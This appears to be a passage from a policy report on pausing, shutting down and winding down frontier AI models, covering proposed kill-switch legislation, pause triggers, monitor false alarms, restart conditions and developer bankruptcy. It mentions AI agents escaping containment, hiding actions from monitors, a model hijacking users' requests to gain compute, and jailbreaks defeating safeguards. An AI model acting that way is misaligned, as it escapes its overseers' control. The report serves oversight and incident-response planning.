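Neither company took a model away from existing users. Anthropic's pause on releases comes closest to a deployment pause, but its older models remain on sale. Anthropic did withdraw two models in June, but only after the government's letter.

Developers had made a stronger promise earlier, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. SB 53 makes such promises slightly harder to break in California, where the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer doesn't follow its own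 published framework.

A company that voluntarily pauses its system can act on a suspicion without proving to a court that an incident has occurred, and it can choose a small measure because it knows which part of the system is at fault. But it also bears the cost of the pause, and may restart early if a competitor is catching up. The disagreement in June shows the limits of voluntary pauses most clearly. The administration saw a national security risk and asked for a pause, while Anthropic saw a narrow problem and kept the models on sale. Neither side published its full evidence, so it isn't clear which was right.

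### Who should hold the power?

The public appears to favour some kind of shutdown power. Lieu and Moran cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. That question concerns what companies must be able to do, so supporters may still disagree about who should give the order.

Newsom argues that California has to act because the federal government leaves regulation to the companies. He also has political reasons to draw this contrast, since CalMatters describes him as widely expected to run for president. Many frontier developers are based in California, so a state order could in practice force a developer to shut down a model for the whole country, including federal agencies that use it. Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather deal with the federal government or with 50 states. He accepts that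 federal rules could override state ones, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further.

Another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would in its original form bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California could then lose the fast reports it needs to use a shutdown power well, even if it kept the power. One of the sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary on November 19 describing a version that would let states keep stricter laws, but no new bill text had followed by the end of the month.

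*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the Secretary, but it is less clear about what an order would shut off. If a travel company built a booking agent on a frontier model and the agent started to hide its actions from the people monitoring it, the Secretary could order the model's developer to suspend the company's account, or to stop the model itself, which thousands of other businesses may use. The requirement that orders be proportionate points to suspending the account, but the bill leaves that judgement to the Secretary.

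Their objection about when a shutdown is justified is even stronger here, because the definition of loss of control sets no minimum level of harm. AI agents often do things their operators didn't intend, and many of these mistakes are trivial. An administration that wanted to punish a company for criticising the president could probably find one and call it an incident. The Secretary would both make that finding and hear the first appeal, and the two officials the Secretary must consult also work for the president. Information that companies give the department would be exempt from public records laws, so outsiders might struggle to check the official account. An administration could also protect a company it liked, since the bill says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order.

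The sponsors reply that the government has already shown it will stop models without a suitable law. They complain in their announcement that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process". The bill would be an improvement on this point, because a Secretary who used it would have to identify an incident, explain the order to Congress and defend it before an appeals court. The June letter is not known to have required any of these steps.

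That protection would apply only when the government chose to use the new law. The bill amends the Homeland Security Act but leaves export controls unchanged, so an administration could send another letter from the Commerce Department if it couldn't point to a covered incident or didn't want to defend its decision in court.

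## How could an AI deployment pause follow the model of a trading halt?

Exchanges decide in advance what triggers a trading halt, what it covers, how long it lasts, who controls it and how trading restarts. Rules for stopping AI systems usually leave some of these questions open. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could run again.

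An AI deployment pause could begin with the automatic suspension of one customer's account. A developer's monitoring software might detect that the customer's agent has connected to a computer without permission, and suspend the account for one hour. During that hour, an employee on duty would read the agent's logs and either let the suspension end or extend it. If the fault affects the whole model, more senior people could withdraw the model for everyone, then bring it back in a restricted form until tests show that the repair works. The one-hour length is only an example, but published proposals contain most of the other parts.

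### Choosing a trigger

AI has no equivalent of the S&P 500, a public number that no single firm controls. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), useful thresholds for AI have to be a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

The computing power used to train a model is relatively easy to measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends it as a trigger for pausing AI development, because tests of a model's abilities can miss unknown dangers. But most of a model's training is over by the time customers use it, so this measure can't be used to detect when a deployed model starts to misbehave. A deployment pause needs a trigger that responds to events or new evidence.

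Observed harm is the hardest trigger to dispute, but it is also the last to appear. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's draft would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. None of the break-ins of 2026 is known to have caused harm on that scale. Investigators also need time to establish that a model caused the harm, so software can't decide whether this trigger has been met.

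A confirmed unauthorised action can come before any harm, and software can check for one by comparing an agent's actions with a list of permitted ones. This check would have suited Anthropic's misconfigured tests, because a monitor could have suspended the agent at its first outside connection, regardless of how Claude interpreted its surroundings. The list is harder to write for a general assistant, because customers expect it to do almost anything.

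The right response to a security breach depends on what the intruder did. Switching off the developer's own service doesn't affect a stolen copy of the weights, but customers shouldn't be using a model that the intruder may have altered.

A capability test can reveal a danger before anyone exploits it. Such a test would cover a model that could help an amateur make a virus, but the AI Kill Switch Act probably would not. A developer can commit in advance to holding back any model that scores above a certain level. Withdrawing a model already in service is a harder decision, because its safeguards may block the dangerous ability and, as Anthropic argued in June, competitors may offer models with the same ability.

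The same fault can also appear in several developers' models, for example when one jailbreak works on two companies' models in the same month. Staff at a single company may never see the pattern, so somebody has to collect reports from all the developers. Pausing every affected model at once could leave customers without an alternative.

| Trigger | What software could do at once | What needs human judgement |
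|---|---|---|
| Observed harm | Preserve the records | Whether the model caused the harm |
| Confirmed unauthorised action | Suspend the agent or account | Whether to stop the whole model |
| Security breach | Lock access to the weights | Whether customers can still trust the model |
| Capability test result | Hold back a release | Whether to withdraw a model already in service |
| Same fault at several developers | Alert the other developers | Whether to pause several models together |

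Developers' own policies are often vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to pause development "when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary. Mengesha (2026) suggests in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies are vague because a written trigger exposes their trade-offs and limits their managers' freedom, which managers value when competition is intense.

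### Mehta's warning system

Under Mehta's 2026 proposal, someone agrees in advance to carry out a particular response if a danger is discovered. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, and Mehta suggests extending it to public releases later.

Developers' own testers, outside experts and government evaluators would send a government coordinator standardized reports of dangerous abilities, signs that a model was escaping control, security breaches, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. The coordinator would rank each report by severity and pass it to the specialist group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage of models. Each group would be independent of the company that sent the report. It would have its first steps ready, such as cutting a model's network access, and would take extreme cases to the National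 Security Council.

An outside group with a duty to respond might have helped in May, when a team at OpenAI first noticed some of its agents' activity. The group could have started asking questions, but the team would still have had to recognise that what it had seen was worth reporting.

Mehta proposes that in the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receive the reports and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, assess them. Neither can currently require companies to report, so he would start with a voluntary trial.

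The system would also measure each model's risk in advance, much as bank regulators require more capital against riskier loans. Its main measure is effective compute-at-risk (ECAR), an estimate of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, measured in basic arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is the model's reach, on a similar scale, where 1 matches the most widely deployed system.

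Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a long memory but can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it can write to a software pipeline that feeds other products, so its reach is 0.15. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The developer has disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper estimates, which give about 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵. Disclosing more could narrow the range and might move the agent to a less strict tier.

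Another measure, cumulative red-team hours, counts the time experts have spent attacking the model. It gives more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
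| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The example requires 1,000 weighted hours of testing, so the agent needs more, even though people have spent 1,680 hours testing it. The remaining measure, the alignment robustness score, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks. The agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75.

These results lead to a partial pause. The agent loses access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, works under tighter network limits, and can't gain users or tools. The researchers can keep using it for other work. All the weights and thresholds are placeholders that a trial would have to replace.

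The basic restrictions would depend on trailing measures calculated over weeks to a few quarters. An immediate trigger, such as a test result above a preset level, could tighten the restrictions before those measures changed. Mehta would also track how fast the measured risk was growing across the leading developers. If that risk surged, the coordinator would have to decide whether to tighten the rules for all of them and explain its decision publicly.

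ECAR is better suited to deciding how cautious to be in general than to detecting an emergency. Because it multiplies its factors, a powerful model in a sandbox scores close to zero. OpenAI's agents would have had a low score for reach until they found a way out. Mehta would set a minimum reach for very capable models and recalculate whenever a model's reach changed, but in July nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents' reach had changed. ECAR's scales are also relative, so if a competitor launches a more autonomous agent, every other model's autonomy score falls, although none of them has become safer.

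### From one account to a whole data centre

Like a trading halt, an AI pause can be narrow. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how the developer of a hosted model can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable a feature, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The developer can also combine these measures, for example by limiting most customers while emergency services keep full access.

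How narrowly a developer can pause an AI system depends on the controls it has built beforehand. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that in February 2024 Google paused only Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after a problem with its output. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all users because it couldn't single out foreign ones.

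*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maps the places where someone could intervene in an AI system. It explains that each level of the system has its own controls, and the company that operates them may not be the model's developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad options. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader measures generally disrupt more people who have nothing to do with the incident.

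CSET advises finding out where the incident comes from, choosing the least disruptive measure that would stop it, contacting whoever controls that measure, and checking that it worked. Blocking the account may be enough to stop a customer who misuses a model. If an agent has escaped without its developer's knowledge, several companies may have to act together. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were behind it, so it couldn't have asked OpenAI to switch them off.

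Early proposals left these decisions mostly to developers. O'Brien and colleagues addressed individual companies, while Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) covered several at once. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause related research and notify the others, which would pause similar work. They would resume after putting adequate safety measures in place. Public pressure, a contract or a law could hold developers to the scheme.

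A contract of this kind might break competition law, because rivals that agree to pause their work are agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may discourage companies from cooperating, and wants US lawmakers or regulators to specify what cooperation is allowed.

Later proposals kept the graduated steps but applied them more widely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) emphasised that developers need preset thresholds and continuous monitoring to use such steps. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) extended them to markets where many AI agents trade with each other. Automatic measures would start by slowing particular agents or making their transactions more expensive, and could end by pausing all non-essential activity.

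*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes measures as severe as cutting off networks and electricity, and distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance by an AI system. It recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, because breaking the connection ends the problem. A system working against its operators may adapt or hide copies of itself, so for that case the paper proposes increasingly severe steps, each authorised by people and kept in place until they have verified that the danger is over.

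The most ambitious proposals of 2026 cover development as well as deployment. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a temporary ban on improving frontier models as the simplest option for the US government. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. This would be almost the reverse of a deployment pause, since existing models would stay in service while work on their successors stopped.

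A narrow stop requires more than legal authority. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where someone could have stopped an AI agent but didn't, the missing element was mostly technical capacity.

### What false alarms would cost

An automatic trigger will sometimes stop a model when no incident has occurred. When real incidents are rare, even an accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms.

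As an illustration, suppose monitoring software sends out 10,000 alerts, of which 1 percent concern real incidents. A trigger then decides which alerts should cause a pause. It fires on 95 percent of the real incidents and 5 percent of the harmless alerts:

| | Real incidents | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Pauses | 95 | 495 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 pauses, or about 16 percent, are justified. If every pause costs the same, each justified pause must avert harm worth about 6.2 times that cost to offset the cost of all 590.

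Catching the last five real incidents would barely change this, because even a trigger that caught all 100 would be right only 17 percent of the times it fired. Reducing false alarms from 5 percent of harmless alerts to 1 percent would instead raise the figure to 49 percent, but a stricter trigger usually misses more real incidents.

Existing detectors can do worse than the one in the example. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested software that looks for agents under an attacker's control. With attacks in 2 percent of cases, one detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The share of its alerts that were correct fell from about 12 percent when all the harmless cases were ordinary to 4 percent when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

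*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that a smaller share of alarms were false, between 39 and 58 percent across several safety monitors. Unsafe behaviour may have been more common in its test data than in everyday use. Even at that rate, people may stop responding to alarms after repeated false ones.

A pause can also do more harm than the failures it prevents. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. In one setting, a monitor meant to have a 5 percent false alarm rate had a rate of almost 10 percent. It also missed some failures and caught others late, so resetting the robot at every alarm had worse results overall than never intervening.

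The example can show why a short, narrow pause is a better automatic response. Suppose that withdrawing a model from every customer for a day costs $10 million. If all 590 alarms triggered a withdrawal, the total cost would be $5.9 billion, or about $62 million for each real incident caught. Suspending a single account for an hour might cost $1,000. The same 590 alarms would cost $590,000, or about $6,200 for each real incident.

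Human reviewers can use that hour to decide whether a longer pause is necessary. Suppose they recognise all 95 real incidents and wrongly confirm 25 of the 495 false alarms. If every confirmed case led to a full day's withdrawal, 79 percent of the 120 withdrawals would be justified. The total cost would be about $1.2 billion, or $13 million for each real incident. In practice, most confirmed cases would need a milder response.

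A narrow pause works only if it contains the danger while someone investigates. Knight Capital's software did its damage in less than an hour, and suspending one account wouldn't stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere. If a missed incident could cost billions, a broad automatic pause might be worthwhile even if most of its alarms were false. But a broad pause also does more harm when the alarm is false. Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down power grids and other critical infrastructure for this reason.

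### Who could extend a pause

An AI pause could end automatically, as a trading halt does, unless a reviewer confirms an incident. After a confirmed incident, it makes more sense for the pause to continue until someone shows that the model is safe.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the handover from software to people with an invented case. Between 1 and 2 a.m., a model starts giving many users answers unrelated to their questions. Complaints pass a preset limit of 3 percent, so software suspends the model for everyone except a small group of essential customers. Security staff finish examining the answers by 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows a written plan and shuts the model down completely. Tests later show that the model had been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power.

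The company in this story can act at night because it decided in advance who may give the order. Exempting essential customers is risky, since the model keeps misbehaving for them until the full shutdown. Those customers need a fallback, such as an older model or a human operator.

It can make sense to let many people start a pause but fewer end it. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop production. In the COVID-19 trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to resume, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. An AI developer's engineers could likewise suspend a model when they suspect a problem, while a long withdrawal or a return to full service would need approval from someone who doesn't profit from the model's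 sales.

Gruetzemacher adds that if the circuit breaker is compromised, the system should disconnect by default. That is reasonable for an experimental agent, but disconnecting a model that a hospital relies on could itself cause harm, so the default there should be to switch to the backup system.

### Restarting a paused model

Unlike investors, who can change their minds during a trading halt, a model doesn't change just because it is paused. If it returns with the same weights, tools and instructions, it may well do the same thing again, so whoever restarts it needs to know what went wrong. OpenAI's staff did not know what had gone wrong when they restarted their tests in early July.

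*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) sets the strictest of the proposed conditions for restarting a model. If a model has caused losses because its abilities exceeded its safeguards, the operator would have to halt it, audit everything it did during that period and repair the damage. The model could run again only after someone had checked the safeguards against the abilities it had shown. This would be excessive for a brief suspension over a false alarm, but a confirmed break-in justifies it.

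A model can also come back in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests a "safe mode" for diagnosis before normal service resumes. After the June order, Anthropic trained a filter to block the method that had been shown to bypass its safeguards. Access returned in steps, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* describes the return as the end of a weeks-long dispute. The repair and staged return are a useful precedent, but customers had no published conditions for predicting when the model would come back.

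Many customer contracts require a service to be available a certain percentage of the time, which can push a developer to restart too early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that these contracts include an exception for emergencies. They also want outside testers to check a repair, and suggest permanently retiring a model if nobody can fix it reliably.

### Would developers rush or hide their work?

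The magnet effect arises because traders fear that a halt will trap them. A developer that expects restrictions at a certain level of ability may have a similar reason to hurry, for example by releasing a model before the rule takes effect. The developer also has options that a trader lacks, because it runs many of the tests and keeps the records that show whether it has reached the threshold.

A developer might get around a limit on training compute while staying just below it on paper. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can train a model on the output of a stronger one and get comparable abilities with much less computing power. They can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computing power on each answer, which doesn't count towards a limit on training.

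A trigger based on unauthorised actions gives developers little reason to rush, since no company gains if its agents break out sooner. Companies would instead be tempted to hide what happened, for example by keeping fewer logs, interpreting "unauthorised" narrowly or treating a break-in as a routine software fault.

To discourage rushing, Mehta would tighten controls gradually, using trailing measures, so that crossing a threshold a week early brings little advantage. He would also let developers help set the thresholds, to make them more willing to accept the result. Lifland and colleagues would limit which models a company may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A training date is harder to manipulate than a test score, though an auditor would still have to verify it.

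Mehta borrows from bank regulation to discourage developers from manipulating the scores. Large banks can use their own models to calculate how risky their assets are, but under the latest rules the result can't fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. Mehta would have AI developers publish their own risk score next to one from standard tables, and outside auditors could investigate a large gap. Lifland and colleagues recommend keeping some capability tests private so that developers can't prepare their models for them.

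Concealment is harder to deal with because an auditor can't check a record that nobody made. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for laws that would place evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. These evaluators could see internal messages and unfinished investigations that would never appear in a formal report, but only if the company gives them the access it has promised.

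Money can also change the incentives. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies would file their emergency plans in advance, including what would trigger them. A company could also be required to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share the cost of withdrawing a model through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for large losses. The scope of the pause matters too, because an engineer has less reason to keep quiet if a report is likely to interrupt one customer's service for an hour than if it is likely to shut down the company's main product.

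## What would a wind-down plan for an AI developer contain?

A deployment pause is for a model that will probably return, while a wind-down plan is for a model that may never return or a company that is closing. Withdrawing a model and closing a company need separate plans, because a dangerous model has to stop running, while a bankrupt company's useful model has to keep running until customers can leave.

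A dangerous model can also bankrupt its developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion, which an AI disaster might create, would probably have bankrupted most AI start-ups at the time. Its valuations are out of date (it puts Anthropic at about $60 billion), but much of an AI company's value still lies in its staff and know-how, which it can't quickly sell to pay victims.

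### Retiring a dangerous model

The plan should start with an inventory of the model's copies. Besides the copies that serve customers, a developer may have backups, research copies, and versions adapted for particular clients. Cloud companies that resell the model may have copies on their machines, and outside testers may have others. If the list is incomplete, the developer could switch off its public service while a forgotten copy keeps running.

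The inventory should also cover everything that depends on the model, including the developer's own tools. If the developer uses the model to monitor its other agents, switching it off without a replacement would leave those agents unmonitored.

A developer cannot, under any plan, recall weights that it has published or someone has leaked, as *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) and *Who Can Say No?* (2026) both recognise. For these copies, the plan can only provide for warning users and helping others defend themselves.

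The developer should decide which copies of a model to shut down first based on what each copy can do. It should start with agents that have tools and internet access, because they can do harm without waiting for a customer's next request. Staff should save the logs before they switch off any machines, since temporary records may be lost when the machines shut down. The developer then moves customers who provide critical services to a fallback and closes access for everyone else.

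After the shutdown, the developer has to decide whether to keep the weights. Investigators may need them to find out what went wrong, and deleting them would rule out bringing the model back. But someone could steal any copy that remains. A reasonable compromise is to keep one encrypted copy offline, delete the rest, and split the key between the developer and an outside custodian so that neither can unlock it alone. The developer should also store the logs and instructions, because the weights alone don't show what an agent did.

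A wind-down plan should set out what users will be told when the service ends. For deactivating an AI system, the US standards agency NIST recommends a communication plan that covers the reasons, workarounds, alternative processes and a contact for questions. A hospital could use this information to decide whether to switch to an older model or have staff do the work by hand.

The developer needs to test the fallback with real customers, because an older model may be slower, may reject instructions written for its successor, or may have the same flaw. It could move a few customers to the fallback for an hour every quarter. The conditions for returning the withdrawn model to service can be the same as for a long pause, but the plan should also set a date for deciding whether to retire it permanently. Otherwise the weights could sit in storage for years with nobody clearly responsible for guarding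 them.

### What Anthropic's safety policy promises

Mehta, who models AI retirement plans on bank living wills, treats the early versions of Anthropic's safety policy as a partial example because they contained commitments to pause. He says a 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are public lists of safety goals. This is broadly correct, but the old commitments were weaker than he implies, and some commitments to delay remain.

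The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, confirm that the February 2026 rewrite dropped this commitment, but add that it was always conditional. The first version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency", and the second let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

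The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or if every competitor at that level can make a strong argument that its risks are under control. A model counts as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automated research. Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. Mengesha describes developers' policies as containing firm commitments to halt, but this no longer fits Anthropic's policy.

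Even the old commitment covered only whether to train or release a model, so it would not have served as a wind-down plan. It did not specify where the copies were, who would guard them or what customers would use instead. The July policy has no procedure for retiring a model in service or for closing the company.

### What bankruptcy would do with an AI company

No American court has yet handled the bankruptcy of a frontier AI developer. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, finds virtually no cases that show how courts would treat AI assets. The start-up Builder.ai went into bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, but that case mostly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its AI.

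A company can try to reorganise under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, usually with its managers still in charge, or liquidate under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells its property. In both cases an "automatic stay" immediately stops creditors from collecting old debts. Ward and Smith's *Intellectual Property in Bankruptcy* explains that the stay also forbids them to take or control the company's property. A lender with a claim on the weights therefore can't just copy them.

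The bankruptcy stay stops creditors from seizing the developer's assets, but it doesn't provide money to run the servers. A developer that spends $3 million a day and earns $2 million still needs another $1 million every day after it files. It can ask the court to approve a new loan that ranks ahead of older debts, but if no one is willing to lend, the model goes offline.

Contracts with cloud companies are easier to handle. A bankrupt company can generally keep the contracts it needs, drop burdensome ones and transfer valuable ones to a buyer, even if the contract terms forbid it. A developer could keep the data centre that serves its customers and give up one it had reserved for future training.

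Licences for other people's software, data or patents are harder to keep or transfer in bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis explains that a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive licence without the owner's consent. US federal courts disagree about whether it also needs consent to keep the licence, but in the circuits that include California and Delaware it may, even if it has no plan to sell. A small supplier could then delay the rescue of a large model, so a developer should negotiate this consent while it is still solvent.

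According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, customers who license technology from the developer can keep many of their rights if they continue to pay royalties. A cloud company that already holds a licensed copy of the weights might be able to keep running the model. Someone who only sends requests to the developer's servers probably couldn't, because a right to use the model doesn't require anyone to keep the servers on. This protection applies only to what the Bankruptcy Code counts as intellectual property. Weights may qualify as a trade secret while they remain secret, but no court has settled this.

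*11 U.S.C. § 363* restricts the sale of customer data if the company told individuals that it wouldn't transfer their personal information to outsiders and that policy was in force when it filed for bankruptcy. Jimerson Birr's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) stresses that the data can still be sold. The sale can go ahead if it is consistent with the policy. Otherwise the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman and find that the sale wouldn't break other laws.

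The bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how this can work. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Wins Approval of $305 Million Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025) reports that the sale covered the genetic data of more than 13 million customers and that several states objected. The ombudsman's report was more than 200 pages long, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). The buyer, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, promised to improve the privacy policies and continue to let customers delete their data. The judge considered the deal a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025). It would be much harder to describe a sale of people's chatbot conversations to an advertising company that way.

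Bankruptcy law can't make engineers stay, and they may want to leave because their shares in the company may be worthless and competitors will be trying to hire them. The developer can offer bonuses to people who remain until the service closes, although the Bankruptcy Code places restrictions on paying them to senior executives. The bonuses are as important for the staff who guard the weights as for those who run the model, since there may be nobody else who knows how the security systems work.

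### Who could buy the weights?

A bankrupt company can often sell its main assets at auction within a few months, free of most old debts. An AI developer's model weights could go to a competitor, an investment fund or a lender. According to the National Law Review, a lender may be able to bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. A lender that only wanted security for its loan could then end up owning a frontier model with no one qualified to guard it.

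In a bankruptcy sale, the court would appoint an ombudsman for personal data if the privacy policy required one, but the Bankruptcy Code has no similar procedure for dangerous model weights. The court would mainly consider whether the sale was fair to creditors. Once a sale to a good-faith buyer closes, an appeals court generally can't reverse it unless someone obtained a stay beforehand. Even a reversal might achieve little, because the buyer could have copied the weights. Any safety review therefore has to come before the sale, and bidders should test the model through hosted access without receiving the weights.

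The main check on a foreign buyer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that can review a foreign purchase of an American business. The president can block the purchase, even if the business is bankrupt. But CFIUS doesn't screen purely American buyers, and a sale of weights without staff or customers might not count as the purchase of a business. Export controls could fill part of this gap. The government used them in June to restrict two Anthropic models.

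### Safety law still applies

The automatic stay has an exception for government agencies enforcing their "police and regulatory power". The current text, quoted in Buchanan's *Police and Regulatory Powers, Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code*, lets an agency begin or continue a case and enforce any resulting judgment except one for money. It also covers steps to take control of the company's property, which older guidance for government lawyers treated as outside the exception.

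Gatti (2024) explains that courts generally let the government continue actions against a bankrupt company that carry out public policy, but stop actions that protect the government's own financial interest. *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator*, older guidance from the U.S. Department of Justice, describes a case in which a court upheld the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to revoke a bankrupt airline's operating certificate. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably order a bankrupt developer to keep a model off. The Secretary could also seek a penalty, but would have to collect it through the bankruptcy case like other creditors.

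The exception applies even if the company has stopped doing business. This matters for AI because a model's weights can still be dangerous after its developer closes. But a bankruptcy court can sometimes use its general powers to block an agency. One court did so because the agency's proceedings would have distracted the debtors from reorganising, and the debtors seemed unlikely to repeat their conduct.

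A bigger weakness is that agencies need a safety law to enforce. A private agreement with an outside supervisor may not survive bankruptcy, since the developer could try to drop it as a burdensome contract. *Who Can Say No?* recognises that a laboratory could also escape such an agreement by withdrawing, restructuring or moving its work abroad. It proposes that investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. These conditions would put some pressure on a bankrupt company, which would need new money and computing power to continue. But *Who Can Say No?* concludes that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems needs legislation.

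### Who depends on one provider?

A developer's size is a poor guide to how much harm its closure would cause. An app that writes holiday greetings may have millions of users who could manage without it, while a few dozen hospitals may rely on a much smaller service. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal by the think tank New Consensus for dealing with failed banks and AI companies, combines several tests: whether health care, energy, finance or government depends on the company, whether competitors could absorb its customers, how closely it is connected to the financial system, and how large it is.

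How quickly customers can switch to another developer depends on how they use the model. A student can open another chatbot in a minute. A software company may be able to redirect its requests to a competitor the same day, but the instructions it wrote for the old model may work badly with the new one. A bank that uses the model to detect fraud may have to retest the whole system before it can trust the results.

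Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June is the closest recent case to a wind-down. Customers had almost no warning, but they could switch to the company's other models. The episode is therefore better evidence about retiring a model than about a bankruptcy, which could remove every model at once. A short outage is even weaker evidence about bankruptcy, because customers can often wait for service to return.

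Competitors may also lack the computers to serve a failed developer's customers. Suppose three developers handle 40, 35 and 25 percent of all requests, and each could take on 10 percent more than it does now. If the largest closes, the other two can absorb only 6 of its 40 percentage points. The remaining 34 would go unserved until the other two take over the failed company's computers or find more elsewhere. A fallback contract that works when one customer switches may fail when all of them switch at once, so critical customers need capacity that a provider has reserved for them.

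### The "too big to fail" debate

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in an interview with *The Wall Street Journal*. According to Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made clear that the government wasn't offering a bailout. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed away from Friar's idea.

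Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a rescue. He thinks the company gains more from the impression that the government wouldn't let it fail, which reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw support for the industry. Friar's remark damaged that impression because it forced the White House to take a position.

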